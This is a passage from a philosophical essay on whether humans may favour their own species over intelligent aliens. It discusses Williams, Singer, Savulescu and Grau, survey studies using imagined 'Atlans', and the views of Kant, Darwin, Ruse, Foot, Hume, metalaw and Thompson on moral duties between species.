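Much of the later debate concerns two replies to Williams, one by Singer and a longer one by the bioethicist Julian Savulescu. Grau (2016) answers both in *A Sensible Speciesism?*.

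Singer answers Williams's last question with "I'm on the side that does what is right." He thinks it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would ever decide to remove humanity. But if removing humanity were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he thinks we should reject the instinct to side with our own species. Singer thus accepts the conclusion that Williams meant as an objection to impartial theories.

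Savulescu argues that species membership is arbitrary because it consists only in being able to interbreed or having certain chromosomes. He imagines discovering that half the people around us are made of silicon rather than carbon. We probably would not mind much, so he concludes that species does not really matter to us. Grau replies that Williams had in mind the everyday idea of a human being, which is older than genetics. Grau thinks we would count our silicon neighbours as human in that sense.

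A similar case supports Grau's account of how people use the word "human". *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really* (Jaquet, 2025) discusses Travis Timmerman's example of a baby called Anomaly. She has human parents and looks human, but a mutation has changed her DNA so much that she could never have children with a human. Her mental powers will never exceed a dog's. Timmerman expects people who favour humans to give up their view when they realise that Anomaly is not genetically human. Jaquet, a critic of speciesism, expects them to insist that she obviously is human and that the genetic definition is wrong.

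However, a concept broad enough to include silicon neighbours, who look like us and have always lived among us, may not exclude Martians for long. A twin human who moved in next door would soon seem human too, and the great-grandchildren of Martian immigrants might eventually seem human despite their tentacles. If Martians could become "human" by sharing our lives, then unfamiliarity, more than biology, would separate them from us.

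Savulescu and Grau also disagree about what ordinary practices reveal. Doctors let some patients with severe brain damage die, which Savulescu takes as evidence that we value persons rather than humans. Grau replies, with an example from Cora Diamond, that we do not eat our dead, even though a corpse has no mental capacities. McMahan accepts that such practices are hard to justify under *moral individualism*, his view that how we should treat a being depends on its own characteristics. But he asks whether this counts against the theory or against the practices.

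Another disagreement is about whether all reasons depend on motivation. Williams held that people have a reason to do something only if they could decide to do it by deliberating soundly from what already motivates them. Savulescu objects that parents who did not care about their children would then have no reason to care. Grau replies that deliberation and imagination might lead such parents to care. He adds that even if some reasons do not depend on motivation, one of them could be a reason for humans to care about humanity. So this dispute does not settle whether humans may favour humans.

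Many utilitarians describe impartial morality by imagining an ideal observer who takes in everyone's suffering equally. Williams thought that anyone who really did this would find it unbearable and want to annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu object that the observer would take in everyone's happiness too. Grau doubts that this would much console a sane and decent person who felt all the world's suffering. He may be right, but we can give everyone's interests equal weight without feeling what they feel, as a judge does when treating two strangers fairly.

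Diamond's *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice* (2018) argues that critics such as Singer and McMahan have misunderstood Williams's essay, and connects the essay with his wider criticisms of moral theory. If she is right, demanding an impartial theory that permits humans to favour humans misses the point, because Williams did not think ethics could supply one or needed to. This is easier to accept when the outsiders are animals than when they are Martians, who could ask why humans had put them last and would understand if the only answer was that they were not human.

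### The objection from symmetry

If humans may favour each other because they belong to the same species, Martians may favour each other for the same reason. Williams seems to accept this, since he says the only reason we don't have to spell the idea out is that no such creatures live on Earth.

Suppose that a human and a Martian are drowning and a boat has room for one more. On this view, a human captain may choose the human, a Martian captain may choose the Martian, and a captain from a third species has no reason of this kind to prefer either. These claims are consistent, as are the similar claims we make about family loyalty. The two swimmers are the same in all three cases, so the captains' differing reasons do not reflect a difference in the swimmers' worth.

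Fellowship fails the impartiality condition, as McMahan's example of the Martian visitor shows, so it cannot explain why humans have moral status. If fellowship were all that protected a human baby, a Martian would have no reason to spare the baby for its own sake. Yet most people would think a Martian who saw no such reason had overlooked something about the baby.

Someone who favours humans can respond in at least three ways:

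- The modest response is that humans and Martians both have moral status on other grounds, and that fellowship gives humans an additional reason to help one another. A Martian could then have full moral status, and a human could still rescue another human first.
- A bolder response is that everyone should favour humans, including Martians. This would give humans a higher moral status, but it needs the kind of ranking that Williams said nobody could defend.
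- The last response is to do without the idea of moral status. We would then ask only what particular agents have reason to do, given what they care about.

The last response is closest to Williams's own outlook, but it uncomfortably implies that Martians would have no reason to spare us if they cared nothing for outsiders and no sound deliberation could change this. We could fight them, but we could not say that they were ignoring a reason. Williams seems untroubled by this. He says that if aliens proposed to eat us, it would be crazy to debate their rights, and he quotes the philosopher Max Stirner's remark that a tiger is in the right to attack him and he is in the right to strike it down. But a Martian, unlike a tiger, can understand an objection to being a predator.

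Kieran Setiya defends another version of the view in *Humanism* (2019). He argues that some of our reasons for caring about humans do not extend to other animals, and that humans have rights against us that other animals lack. These rights cannot depend on the ability to reason, because he intends his view to respect the equal worth of people born with severe cognitive disabilities.

Setiya's thesis compares humans with other animals, so it does not by itself deny these rights to rational aliens. Being human and being rational might be separate grounds for them. That would be a form of the two-route view, which does not easily explain why a severely impaired human should rank above a severely impaired Martian. It also matters who "us" includes. A Martian who killed a human would violate these rights only if humans have them against everyone, not just against other humans. But then being human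 must give Martians a reason too, and fellowship cannot explain that.

It is also unclear what the relation between fellow humans consists of. Parents and children usually share a history and depend on one another. Two people on different continents may share neither, so their relation is more like that between citizens of a large country. McMahan seems willing to allow slight partiality based on such special relations. But racists also say "he's one of us", so defenders of species loyalty have to explain why shared species justifies partiality better than shared race does. Part of Williams's explanation was that animals cannot answer back. Martians could, so his defence is weakest for the species most like our own.

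### Harm and priority in aid

Ordinary loyalty affects whom we may help first much more than whom we may harm. A mother may save her own child from a fire before she saves a stranger's child, but she may not take a stranger's kidney even if her child needs one.

If species loyalty works in the same way, a human doctor with one dose of medicine might be entitled to give it to a human patient rather than a Martian, but she could not kill a Martian to save the human. Because the reason to aid is easier to outweigh than the reason not to kill, Martians could have full moral status even if humans sometimes helped other humans first. Martians' claim to fair treatment would still limit this favouritism. A single doctor's choice might be acceptable even if a law that always gave Martians the lowest priority was not.

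If loyalty to one's species justified harming others, humans and Martians could take each other's organs, and neither could complain of being wronged. Both species would be safer under a rule against such harm. Self-defence is different, because a person may resist an unjust attacker of any species, including her own. If humans invaded Mars to enslave its people, a human who fought for the Martians might be disloyal, but it is hard to believe that loyalty should have decided which side she took.

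Neither Williams nor Grau claims that loyalty excuses everything. Williams thinks that opponents of speciesism often have a point about particular policies towards animals. Grau says that being human can matter morally, but does not try to decide when or how much. He adds that a nonhuman animal could in some circumstances have a moral status equal to a human's, or higher.

### Superman and the Atlans

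Williams thought that most people already value humans as humans. Kagan disagrees. Jaquet quotes a passage in which Kagan imagines the villain Lex Luthor trying to kill Superman with kryptonite. Superman is in great pain and may soon die, and Kagan doubts that anyone thinks his interests count for less because he is not human. Kagan concludes that most people are not speciesists. He thinks they value persons and beings who could have been persons, a view he calls modal personism.

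Jaquet objects to this conclusion, first, because people might still be speciesists even if they valued Superman as much as a human. He imagines a white woman called Barb, who treats black people badly but thinks that Asians and Latinos matter as much as white people do. She is plainly a racist, although she does not look down on everyone who isn't white. This is a fair point about the word "speciesist", but it leaves open whether people value intelligent aliens as much as humans. Jaquet's second objection is that, according to experiments, people do not value them equally.

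Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) recruited 2,217 Americans online for the six studies in *Humans first*. Most of the studies asked whom someone should save or help when helping everyone was impossible.

In one of the three studies that compared humans with chimpanzees, species affected participants' choices more than mental capacity did. The 253 participants read about chimpanzees with enhanced minds and then chose who should receive a life-saving medicine. When the human and the chimpanzee had equal mental capacities, 70% chose the human, 27% thought either choice was equally right and 3% chose the chimpanzee. When the chimpanzee had the greater capacities, 53% still chose the human and 29% chose the chimpanzee.

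People already have habits and feelings about chimpanzees, which makes chimpanzees a poor substitute for Martians. Other studies therefore used an invented extraterrestrial species called Atlans. Caviola and colleagues took inspiration from the philosophers Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery, who had used hypothetical extraterrestrials in experiments published in 2012.

In the first Atlan study, 559 participants read about either monkeys or one of two versions of the Atlans. Typical Atlans had advanced minds like ours in one version and basic minds, with a few exceptions, in the other. On the intelligent-species view, a mentally impaired individual has a higher status if most of its species can reason, but the participants' choices did not follow this pattern. They chose the human in 55% of cases when Atlans typically had advanced minds and in 60% when they did not, a difference small enough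 to be due to chance. Participants who read about monkeys chose the human in 85% of cases.

Jaquet relies on this study but overstates its result, writing that most participants would save the human whatever the mental abilities of the two individuals. The 55% is an average over four dilemmas, and in one of them the human had the better mind. When the human had a basic mind and the Atlan an advanced one, the average answer was 4.03 on a scale where 4 meant flipping a coin.

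A later study gives a cleaner test, using humans, Atlans and a second alien species called Bredlans, all with equally advanced minds. The rescuer was a human for 104 participants and an Atlan for the other 110. The table gives the percentages of participants who thought the rescuer should save one individual, flip a coin or save the other.

| Who needs help | A human rescuer should | An Atlan rescuer should |
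|---|---|---|
| Human or Atlan | Save the human 55.8%, flip a coin 43.2%, save the Atlan 1.0% | Save the human 13.6%, flip a coin 46.3%, save the Atlan 40.1% |
| Human or Bredlan | Save the human 48.1%, flip a coin 50.9%, save the Bredlan 1.0% | Save the human 18.2%, flip a coin 71.8%, save the Bredlan 10.0% |
| Atlan or Bredlan | Save the Atlan 2.9%, flip a coin 95.2%, save the Bredlan 1.9% | Save the Atlan 45.5%, flip a coin 48.2%, save the Bredlan 6.3% |

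The first row shows that more than half of the participants, about 58 out of 104, thought that a human should save the human. Almost nobody thought that a human should save the Atlan. This counts against part of Kagan's claim, namely that people do not give humans more weight for being *our* species. But the majority was narrow, and the true share may well be half.

Asking whether an Atlan should save a human or a Bredlan is a better test of moral status, because the rescuer belongs to neither species. If people thought that humans had a higher status, they should want the Atlan to save the human. Only 18% did, and 72% preferred a coin toss. Kagan therefore seems largely right about how most people view Superman's moral status, even if many of them would rescue a human first. Cushing's students, who said that killing E.T. would be murder, could consistently say that they would rescue a human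 first too.

Many participants also accepted that another species may favour its own members, an implication that philosophers raise as an objection. Forty per cent thought that an Atlan should save another Atlan over a human. But more people approved of humans favouring humans than of Atlans favouring Atlans, so some may think that humans matter more in an absolute sense. Caviola and colleagues expected religious people to be especially likely to hold this view, but found no link with religion.

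A final study, with 249 participants, compared helping with harming. When participants could help either a human or an Atlan, but not both, 63% chose the human, but only 35% were willing to harm an Atlan to help a human. For monkeys, the figures were 82% and 57%. People therefore seem to distinguish between helping humans first and harming others for their sake, as the comparison with families suggests they should. The result is only indirect evidence about Martians, because most Atlans in this study had basic minds, but participants gave similar answers when both individuals had basic minds and when both had advanced ones.

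### What such evidence can settle

One explanation of these results is that people use species as a rough guide to mental capacity, as an airline might use a pilot's age as a guide to eyesight. They might then go on favouring humans out of habit, even after reading that an Atlan's mind is just as good. Jaquet tests this idea by imagining glasses that show a bright aura around anyone who is rational and self-aware. If people cared only about mental capacities, those with the glasses would start treating humans without an aura as they now treat animals. Jaquet finds this unbelievable, and most readers will probably agree. But it shows only that people would go on protecting impaired humans, not that they would neglect a Martian who had an aura.

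Research on children suggests that the preference for humans grows stronger with age. Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) gave dilemmas to 622 people, both adults and children aged five to nine. Almost all the adults would save one human over a hundred dogs or pigs. The children often chose several dogs over one human, and most chose ten pigs over one human. According to the Association for Psychological Science, children chose humans somewhat more often when asked what someone who always does the right thing would do, though still less often than adults.

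This might mean that children care less than adults about species, or less about intelligence. *Becoming speciesist*, by Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, addresses that question by varying species and mental capacity separately in dilemmas about humans and monkeys, given to children and adults in the United States and Spain. Neither project used intelligent aliens, so we can't infer that children would treat them more fairly than adults would.

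People may also reason differently when humans are the potential victims. *We are the Earthworms! Aliens Using 3R on Humans* examines how people who work in animal research respond to the idea of aliens experimenting on humans. The "3R" in the title refers to the rules that researchers should replace, reduce and refine their use of animals. Some participants said that these rules could not justify using humans, because humans are self-aware or sophisticated, or just because they are human. They mostly used this distinction to question what the aliens were doing, without questioning what human researchers do to animals. A cleverer species could make the same kind of distinction in its own favour.

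Williams said that loyalty to one's species is an idea we already have. The Atlan studies suggest that about half of Americans who answer online surveys would act on that loyalty, while nearly as many would toss a coin. People elsewhere might answer differently, and anyone might behave differently when faced with a real Atlan. The studies are also evidence against the suggestion that people judge individuals by what is typical of their species.

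But a survey can't establish whether the preference is justified. Caviola, in *The Psychology of Speciesism*, calls such research purely descriptive. He also reports that people who score high on a scale of speciesism tend to score higher for racism and sexism, and suggests that this might make us question speciesism too. The correlation gives us some reason to be suspicious, but attitudes can go together without being equally wrong. Even if loyalty to one's family went together with hostility to foreigners, parents would still be right to care about their children.

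## Whether the same moral duties would bind another species

Martians with full moral status have claims on humans, but humans would also want to know what to expect from them. If Martians reason as well as humans do, they can presumably understand a moral rule and decide whether to follow it. They therefore seem to qualify as moral agents, but that does not mean they would have the same duties as humans.

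Two species can have different duties because their circumstances differ, even if the same basic principles apply to both. Human parents must feed their babies, but parents whose young hatched able to feed themselves would have no such duty. The principle that parents should see that their young get what they need could still apply to both. The difference would be deeper if the basic principles themselves differed between the two species. An act could then be right for one and wrong for the other even when it affected everyone in exactly the same way.

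When another species accepts a practice we condemn, the disagreement may come only from a difference in circumstances. To test this, suppose we learned everything about how the species lived and what the practice did to those affected. If we could then approve of the practice without giving up any of our own principles, only the circumstances differ. Otherwise, either different principles apply to that species or one of the two species is mistaken.

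### Kant's rational beings

Kant thought that basic moral principles are the same for every rational being. In the preface to the *Groundwork*, he argues that a moral law must hold with absolute necessity. A command not to lie would lack this necessity if it depended on some peculiarity of humans, since humans might have been different. So the command applies to other rational beings too, and not being human would not excuse a Martian's lie.

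The same law can still require different things of different beings. Clark (2001), in *Kant's Aliens*, quotes Kant's later statement that a metaphysics of morals cannot rest on anthropology, the study of what humans are actually like, but can be applied to it. A Martian moralist would apply the same law to facts about Martians.

In his *Anthropology from a Pragmatic Point of View* (1798), Kant imagines rational beings on another planet who can only think aloud, whether awake or asleep, alone or in company. He could not see how they would live in peace or respect one another unless they were all "as pure as angels".

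Cohen (2008), in *Kant on Anthropology and Alienology*, explains that human society survives partly because people keep many of their worse thoughts to themselves. Kant did not consider polite people liars. Courteous compliments deceive nobody because everyone knows how to take them, and the duty not to lie does not require people to say everything they think.

Beings who thought aloud could not have a duty to stay tactfully silent, and they could not keep a promise of secrecy. They might instead have duties such as staying away from people they despised. Cohen suggests that their etiquette might change until telling someone he was ugly no longer counted as rude. This makes Kant's gloomy prediction less certain, since beings who had heard each other's every thought from birth might be hard to insult. Either way, their duties would differ from ours even though the moral law would be the same.

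It is harder to know which of our moral convictions come from reason and which from human nature. In another passage of the *Anthropology*, discussed by Clark, Kant says that we cannot describe the character of the human species because we have no experience of a second rational species to compare it with. Without that comparison, we could also easily mistake a human peculiarity for a requirement of reason. Kant would answer that moral knowledge does not come from observing anyone, so a comparison could not correct it. That answer is more convincing for a very general principle, such as not exempting oneself from rules one expects others to follow, than for his stricter conclusions, such as that it is wrong to lie even to save a life.

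### Darwin's hive-bees

Darwin, in *The Descent of Man* (second edition, 1874), approached conscience through natural history. He thought it highly probable that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect was nearly as developed as a human's. He expected this to happen in four steps:

1. Social instincts lead the animal to enjoy the company of its fellows, to feel some sympathy with them and to help them.
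2. As its mind develops, it remembers and compares its past acts. A desire such as hunger fades once satisfied, but the social instinct persists, so the animal regrets having followed the desire at its companions' expense.
3. Language allows the community to express an opinion about how each member should act.
4. Habit strengthens the social instinct and obedience to the community.

Another species' conscience need not resemble ours. Darwin wrote that if humans grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried females would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

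The philosopher Henry Sidgwick replied that a superior bee would surely aspire to a milder solution to the population problem. Darwin doubted this because he believed many human societies had controlled their numbers partly by killing baby girls. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, the religious writer Frances Power Cobbe rebuked him for presenting the bees' brutality as moral. She feared that human virtue would end if his theory were generally accepted. Darwin answered that she had overlooked that bees acquired these instincts for the good of their community.

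Worker bees drive out the males before winter, when the colony cannot spare the food. If that is why they kill, their basic principle may not be so strange. If the colony could survive only by killing some of the brothers, a utilitarian would accept the killing as a tragic necessity, though a Kantian might not. But a species with technology equal to ours could store more food or raise fewer males. If it kept killing healthy brothers who wanted to live and endangered nobody, its circumstances would no longer explain the practice. Sidgwick's remark is a good one because a species that can reason can ask whether its instincts still serve any purpose.

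The example also shows only what intelligent bees would *believe*. Many humans once believed that slavery was right, but their belief did not make it right. Darwin also says that animals extend their social feelings only to members of their own group, not to their whole species. Martians whose consciences developed in this way might treat one another very well and feel no guilt about harming humans.

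### Ruse on evolution and alien morality

The philosopher Michael Ruse put the question about aliens bluntly in the title of a 1985 essay, "Is Rape Wrong on Andromeda?". His general theory implies that no moral truth stands above the feelings of different species. Ruse (1984), in *Evolution and Morality*, argues for this as follows:

1. Humans survive by cooperating. Natural selection has favoured helping relatives, who share one's genes, and helping those who are likely to help in return.
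2. Working out the benefit of each act would take too long. Selection instead produced minds that are disposed to feel that helping is *right*.
3. These dispositions depend on our ancestry. If humans had descended from cave dwellers instead of savannah primates, they might feel morally obliged to eat their children.
4. So morality has no objective foundation. It is a "collective illusion" that makes social life possible.

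Someone could accept that morality evolved and still believe in moral truth. Eyes evolved too, and the things we see with them are real. Ruse once defended this comparison, but he now asks us to imagine two universes identical except that only one contains objective moral truths. Humans evolve in both and form the same moral beliefs. The truths therefore make no difference to what anyone believes, and Ruse thinks an objective morality could not be redundant in this way.

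A believer in moral truth can deny that the second universe is possible. If cruelty is wrong, it is wrong in any universe with the same suffering, just as two and two make four in every universe. Ruse has a better argument when he asks why natural selection should have led us to the moral truth, if there is one. Correct arithmetic helped our ancestors, since someone who saw two lions enter a cave, then two more, and expected only three to come out would be in danger. It is much less obvious that true moral beliefs helped them more than false but useful ones would have.

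In *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science*, Ruse and Wilson (1986) apply this theory to aliens. They find it easy to imagine an intelligent species that considers cannibalism, incest, parricide and eating faeces highly moral. They conclude that one species' ethical code cannot be translated into another's. In their view, morality is relative to a species but not to an individual, because humans share much the same inherited dispositions.

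Many of the practices on their list do not require different basic principles. The table gives some circumstances in which humans could accept each practice without giving up any of their own principles.

| Practice | Facts that could make it acceptable to us | A version we could still condemn |
|---|---|---|
| Eating faeces | The young need it to acquire gut bacteria, as young koalas do | Forcing it on someone to humiliate him |
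| Incest | Inbreeding does no genetic harm, and both parties are adults who freely agree | Abuse of a child by a parent |
| Cannibalism | They eat only the dead, who had wanted this | Killing someone for food |
| Parricide | Aged parents face a long agony and ask their children to end it | Killing a healthy parent for an inheritance |

Ruse and Wilson themselves explain why humans avoid incest by pointing to the effects of inbreeding. Children of siblings suffer more genetic disease, and humans who live closely together before about the age of six rarely feel attracted to each other later, even if they are unrelated. A species that could inbreed safely would be in different circumstances from humans and would probably not have evolved this aversion.

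Rape, the act in Ruse's title, is harder to excuse in this way. On most human views, it is wrong because it overrides the victim's will and usually does great harm. An act on Andromeda that did neither would not be rape, and if it did both, it is difficult to see how the attacker's evolutionary history could make it acceptable. Ruse could say that this judgment only reflects how humans feel, but the victim on Andromeda would object for the same reasons.

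Kracher (2006), in *Meta-Humans and Metanoia*, argues that imaginary aliens help with real moral questions only if they could have evolved in a universe like ours. He adds that they tend to share the philosophy of whoever invented them. Ruse and Wilson list the customs of an imagined species without describing a society that could survive by them. Their own account of biology also suggests that that species and humans would have something in common. Ruse says that animals of many kinds help relatives and return favours, and that these behaviours lead humans to principles close to Kant's and the utilitarians'. If aliens evolved by natural selection and live by cooperating, they may well have arrived at similar principles, at least for dealing with one another.

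Martians might also lack some human emotions. IEET, an institute for the ethics of emerging technologies, has published a discussion of the philosopher Shaun Nichols's argument about intelligent, rational and well-informed Martians who see nothing wrong with torturing puppies, because they lack the emotions that make humans condemn it. On this argument, they are not making an intellectual mistake. Someone who thinks that pain matters whoever feels it can reply that the puppy's pain is a reason to stop, and that these Martians cannot recognise that reason, much as a colour-blind person cannot see some colours. If they can't recognise it, we might hesitate to blame them, but we would still have good reason to protect the puppies.

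### Virtues for another way of life

Philippa Foot's *Natural Goodness* (2001) offers a position between Kant's and Ruse's. Foot thought we judge human character much as we judge other living things. Deep roots are good in an oak because oaks need them to stay upright. A wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't join the hunt is defective, because wolves live by hunting together. Keeping promises is a virtue in humans because they need to be able to rely on each other's word, even when nobody can enforce it. A dying mother, for example, may have only a friend's promise that her children will be safe.

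Another species might need other virtues. Courage would matter less to beings whose bodies quickly repaired any injury. Honesty would be no achievement for Kant's imagined beings who think aloud, though they would need patience with what they heard. On Foot's view, each species has standards of good character that its members can get wrong, so the standards don't simply depend on what those members happen to feel. Yet only the pattern of judgment is certain to be common to all species, namely that a trait is good if members of the species need it to live well. No particular duty, even the duty not to kill, is certain to apply to Martians.

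Some wasps lay their eggs in living caterpillars, which the larvae then eat. Suppose intelligent wasps used humans in this way. Skill in paralysing humans would seem to be an excellence in such a wasp, as skill in hunting is in a wolf. Foot could answer that living well, for a being that can reason, includes responding to good reasons, such as the victims' suffering. But this reason comes from the victims rather than from the wasps' way of life.

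The philosopher John McDowell imagined a wolf that acquires reason and asks why it should join the hunt. Telling it that wolves need to hunt together might not answer the question, because it could then ask why it should do what wolves need. A reasoning wasp could likewise ask whether it should continue its species' way of life.

### Justice between unequal species

Contract theories make some duties depend on how the parties can harm or help each other. Hume provides a basis for this view in *Of Justice*, part of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), where he holds that justice exists only because it is useful. He argues that rules about property would be pointless if nature supplied everything anyone could want, and that people in a famine or a shipwreck may set them aside.

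Hume then imagines rational creatures living among us who are so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He says "the laws of humanity" would bind us to treat them gently, but we would not, properly speaking, be under any restraint of justice towards them, and they could keep their possessions only with our permission. A society requires some degree of equality, he says, and here there would be only command and obedience.

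Hume says this is plainly our situation with animals. He adds that the superiority of Europeans over the "Indians" tempted them to imagine themselves in the same position, and to throw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. The example suggests a danger in his principle, since the stronger side usually decides whether the other is weak enough to fall outside justice.

Hume's defenders usually say that he excludes the weaker creatures from justice but not from morality. Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, replies that the virtue of humanity protects them too little. People may feel for anyone who suffers, but they mostly help those close to them, and Hume treats much kindness as admirable rather than required. The creatures could be victims of inhumanity, but they would have no right to claim protection.

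Hume's theory explains well why rules of property might differ between species. He supposes that a creature with reason but no knowledge of human nature would propose giving the most property to the most virtuous. Among humans this would be ruinous, because merit is hard to judge and everyone overrates their own. The beings Kant imagines, who think aloud, might make this rule work, since none of them could hide a bad motive. Hume also thinks that a species whose members could each survive and reproduce alone would have no use for justice.

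Jan Narveson's "Martians and Morals" (1985) treats relations with aliens as a matter of mutual advantage, so the terms depend on what both sides stand to gain. *Morality and Its Discontents* contrasts this approach with those of John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon, who, unlike Narveson, build some idea of other people's equal moral importance into their contracts.

Suppose that humans and Martians each grow 10 units of food a year. If one species is much stronger, it can seize 8 of the other's units while losing 1 of its own, leaving it with 17 and the weaker species with 2. If the two are equally strong, fighting leaves each with 6. Peace and trade would raise the total to 24. Neither side will accept less than it would get by fighting, and we can assume they divide the gain from peace equally. When one side is stronger, the gain is 24 − 19 = 5, so each side gets 2.5 more than it would without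 an agreement.

| Who is stronger | Without an agreement | With an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Humans 17, Martians 2 | Humans 19.5, Martians 4.5 |
| Neither | Humans 6, Martians 6 | Humans 12, Martians 12 |
| Martians | Humans 2, Martians 17 | Humans 4.5, Martians 19.5 |

Now suppose that humans are stronger in 2200 and Martians are stronger in 2300, but neither species has changed in mind or needs. Humans who thought 4.5 units was a fair share for Martians in 2200 must accept the same share for themselves in 2300. This is uncomfortable but not inconsistent, because the same rule applies to both species at both times. It is also not strange for duties to change with circumstances, since someone who learns to swim may acquire a duty to rescue people from drowning.

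However, strength seems to be the wrong kind of circumstance for duties of justice to depend on. If Martians acquire weapons, humans have a new reason to be careful, but the Martians' hunger matters no more than it did before. In Hume's extreme case, Martians robbed in 2200 could not complain of injustice until they had become strong enough to resist.

A contract theorist can reply that prudent humans would foresee the reversal and offer equal terms at once. If each species had an even chance of being the stronger, the shifting terms would give it an average of (19.5 + 4.5) ÷ 2 = 12 units, while equal terms would guarantee it 12. Parties who disliked risk would choose equal terms. However, the Martians would need a reason to keep the bargain after 2300, when they would gain by breaking it, and a species confident of staying the stronger would have no reason to offer equal terms.

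The example is therefore strong evidence against the claim that *all* duties rest on mutual advantage. It is compatible with a more limited view, in which advantage settles matters such as the price of Martian grain once both sides have ruled out killing and robbery. Peters, in *Cutting the Ethical Pie for Engaging ETI*, classifies aliens by intelligence instead of strength. He would treat hostile aliens who were our intellectual peers as having dignity, even while defending Earth against them. On his approach, the Martians' basic claims would be the same in 2200 as in 2300.

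### Metalaw

Some lawyers have tried to write rules for such encounters in advance. Andrew Haley, an early space lawyer, coined the word *metalaw* in 1956 for a system of law covering all human relations with alien intelligences. *Metalaw and Interstellar Relations* (Freitas, 1977) describes Haley's proposal and a later one by the Austrian jurist Ernst Fasan.

Haley replaced the golden rule, which tells us to treat others as we would wish them to treat us, with a rule to treat others as *they* would wish us to treat them. Haley objected that the golden rule takes human wishes as its guide, so a host who followed it might kill a Martian by welcoming it into a warm room full of oxygen.

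A defender of the golden rule could say that we would want our hosts to consider our needs, so we should consider the Martian's. On that reading, both rules require the host to ask about the air. The rules still differ when Martians want something harmful or excessive. If Martians wanted the Pacific Ocean, Haley's rule, taken literally, would require us to hand it over. Freitas also points out that we can't learn what aliens want without some contact, which may itself damage their society.

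Fasan's eleven rules, published in 1970, put limits on such demands. He derived them from Kant's categorical imperative, the principle of acting only in ways that could hold as a general law. In descending order of importance, as Freitas lists them, they come to this:

- No species may demand the impossible, and none has to obey a rule when doing so would amount to suicide.
- All intelligent species have equal rights in principle, and each may determine its own affairs.
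- Each must avoid harming the others, and each has a right to its own living space and to self-defence.
- Preserving one species takes priority over developing another.
- Those who cause damage must repair it, and all must keep their agreements.
- Helping another species is an ethical principle but not a legal duty.

If Martians wanted the Pacific only to expand their farms, these rules would favour humans, whose survival would be at stake. The rules are less helpful if Martians would die out without the water. The exemption from having to commit suicide ranks above the ban on harm, so Martians could go to war to take the ocean, and humans to keep it, without either side breaking a rule.

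The rules also concern whole species, so they give little guidance about a Martian who flees to Earth from her own government. Fasan's right of self-determination might even require humans to send her back.

Fasan's Kantian starting point matters if Martians are to accept his rules as more than human preferences. If Kant was right, Martians could work out the basic principle for themselves, but if Ruse and Wilson are right, Martians with different moral feelings might understand every step of Fasan's reasoning and not be moved by it. Humans could still offer them a treaty, but its terms would then depend on how much each side had to gain.

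## Whether members of different species can wrong each other

A human who killed a Martian would do something wrong, but he might not *wrong the Martian*, even if humans and Martians both have full moral status and duties. Thompson argued in 2004 that one party can wrong another only if they have more in common than equal minds, and a human and a Martian may not have enough in common.

### Duties to someone

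Thompson begins with a human being called Sylvia. It would be wrong to kill her to move up the waiting list for law school, to save five patients with her organs, or even to stop a tyrant from murdering several other people. Thompson concludes that we have a duty *to Sylvia*, which holds between her and each of us, and that everyone else's needs have little bearing on it.

The law contains both directed and undirected duties. In a private lawsuit, one party complains that another has wronged her, and the court may order him to compensate her. A criminal verdict of "guilty" is about the defendant alone. Criminal law can protect people in the same way that it can protect rare birds and old buildings, even though nobody owes a building anything.

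Directed duties always belong to some system, which Thompson calls an *order of right*. To show how such orders overlap, he imagines a version of the Roman Empire in which the old civil law binds only citizens to citizens, while the "law of peoples" also binds Romans to Greeks and Jews. A game like chess binds anyone who plays it, so a slave with no legal claims on his master can still have claims on him as an opponent. Justice must be another such order, and the puzzle is who belongs to it.

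### The Lombards and the Schlombards

Thompson's main premise is that if you and I belong to the same order and I owe you something, I should normally be able to think "I owe you this", and you should normally be able to think "you owe me this". These have to be the same thought from opposite sides. An order can include individuals who are too young or too ill to have this thought, such as babies, but they must belong to a group whose members typically come to have it.

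The match between the two thoughts must also be no accident. Something, such as a shared upbringing, has to tend to produce the thought in both parties. Thompson explains why with a story about two peoples:

1. The Lombards have a traditional private law, with fixed rituals for making contracts. Across the Alps, the Schlombards have a law with exactly the same rules, which arose independently by a freak accident. Their languages are also exactly alike, and both peoples call themselves "Lombards".
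2. A Lombard and a Schlombard meet by chance in the mountains, and each takes the other for one of his own people. They bargain, perform the ritual and shake hands.
3. Each now believes that he has a legal duty to the other and a legal claim on him.
4. But the Lombard's belief is about Lombard law and the Schlombard's is about Schlombard law. Neither law covers them both, so they have no contract.

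Having the same rules is not enough to have the same law. Turkey adopted the Swiss civil code in 1926 with minor changes, but the result was Turkish law, not an extension of Swiss law. If the Roman Empire had reached both sides of the Alps, the two men could have made a contract using the ritual of the law of peoples.

In another of Thompson's examples, God gives each Hebrew household its own list of commandments, and every list happens to forbid killing any reasonable creature. A visiting Martian would be relieved to hear this. But no household's law requires that outsiders know about it, so the law protects the Martian only as a conservation law protects a rare bird. Someone who killed him would break the commandment without wronging him under it. Thompson thinks the same would be true if God gave one law to all the Hebrews, because the Martian would still be outside the group that receives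 it.

### At first meeting

Suppose a human explorer meets a twin human on a distant planet. They agree to exchange water for food, and each thinks, "If I kept everything, I would wrong him." Their thoughts match perfectly, but twin humans come from a separate line of descent, and nothing in the two histories explains the match. If justice works as contract law does, the explorer is thinking about human justice and his companion about twin-human justice. Like the Lombard and the Schlombard, they then cannot wrong each other.

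Meeting a Martian raises an extra doubt, because Martians might have no idea of owing anything to anyone. Thompson sees no reason why every intelligent species should have this idea. A being could be very good at predicting what others will do and at getting what it wants, yet treat everyone else only as an obstacle or a tool. If the Martian does have the idea, it again matches ours only by accident.

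### Three theories and their prices

Thompson tests three theories of what could unite the parties. The table shows whom a human could wrong on each.

| What unites the parties | A human with unconnected customs | A twin human or Martian at first meeting |
|---|---|---|
| A shared practice (Hume) | No | No |
| A shared life form (Aristotle, Foot) | Yes | No |
| Shared rationality (Kant) | Yes | Yes, but only if the agreement is no accident |

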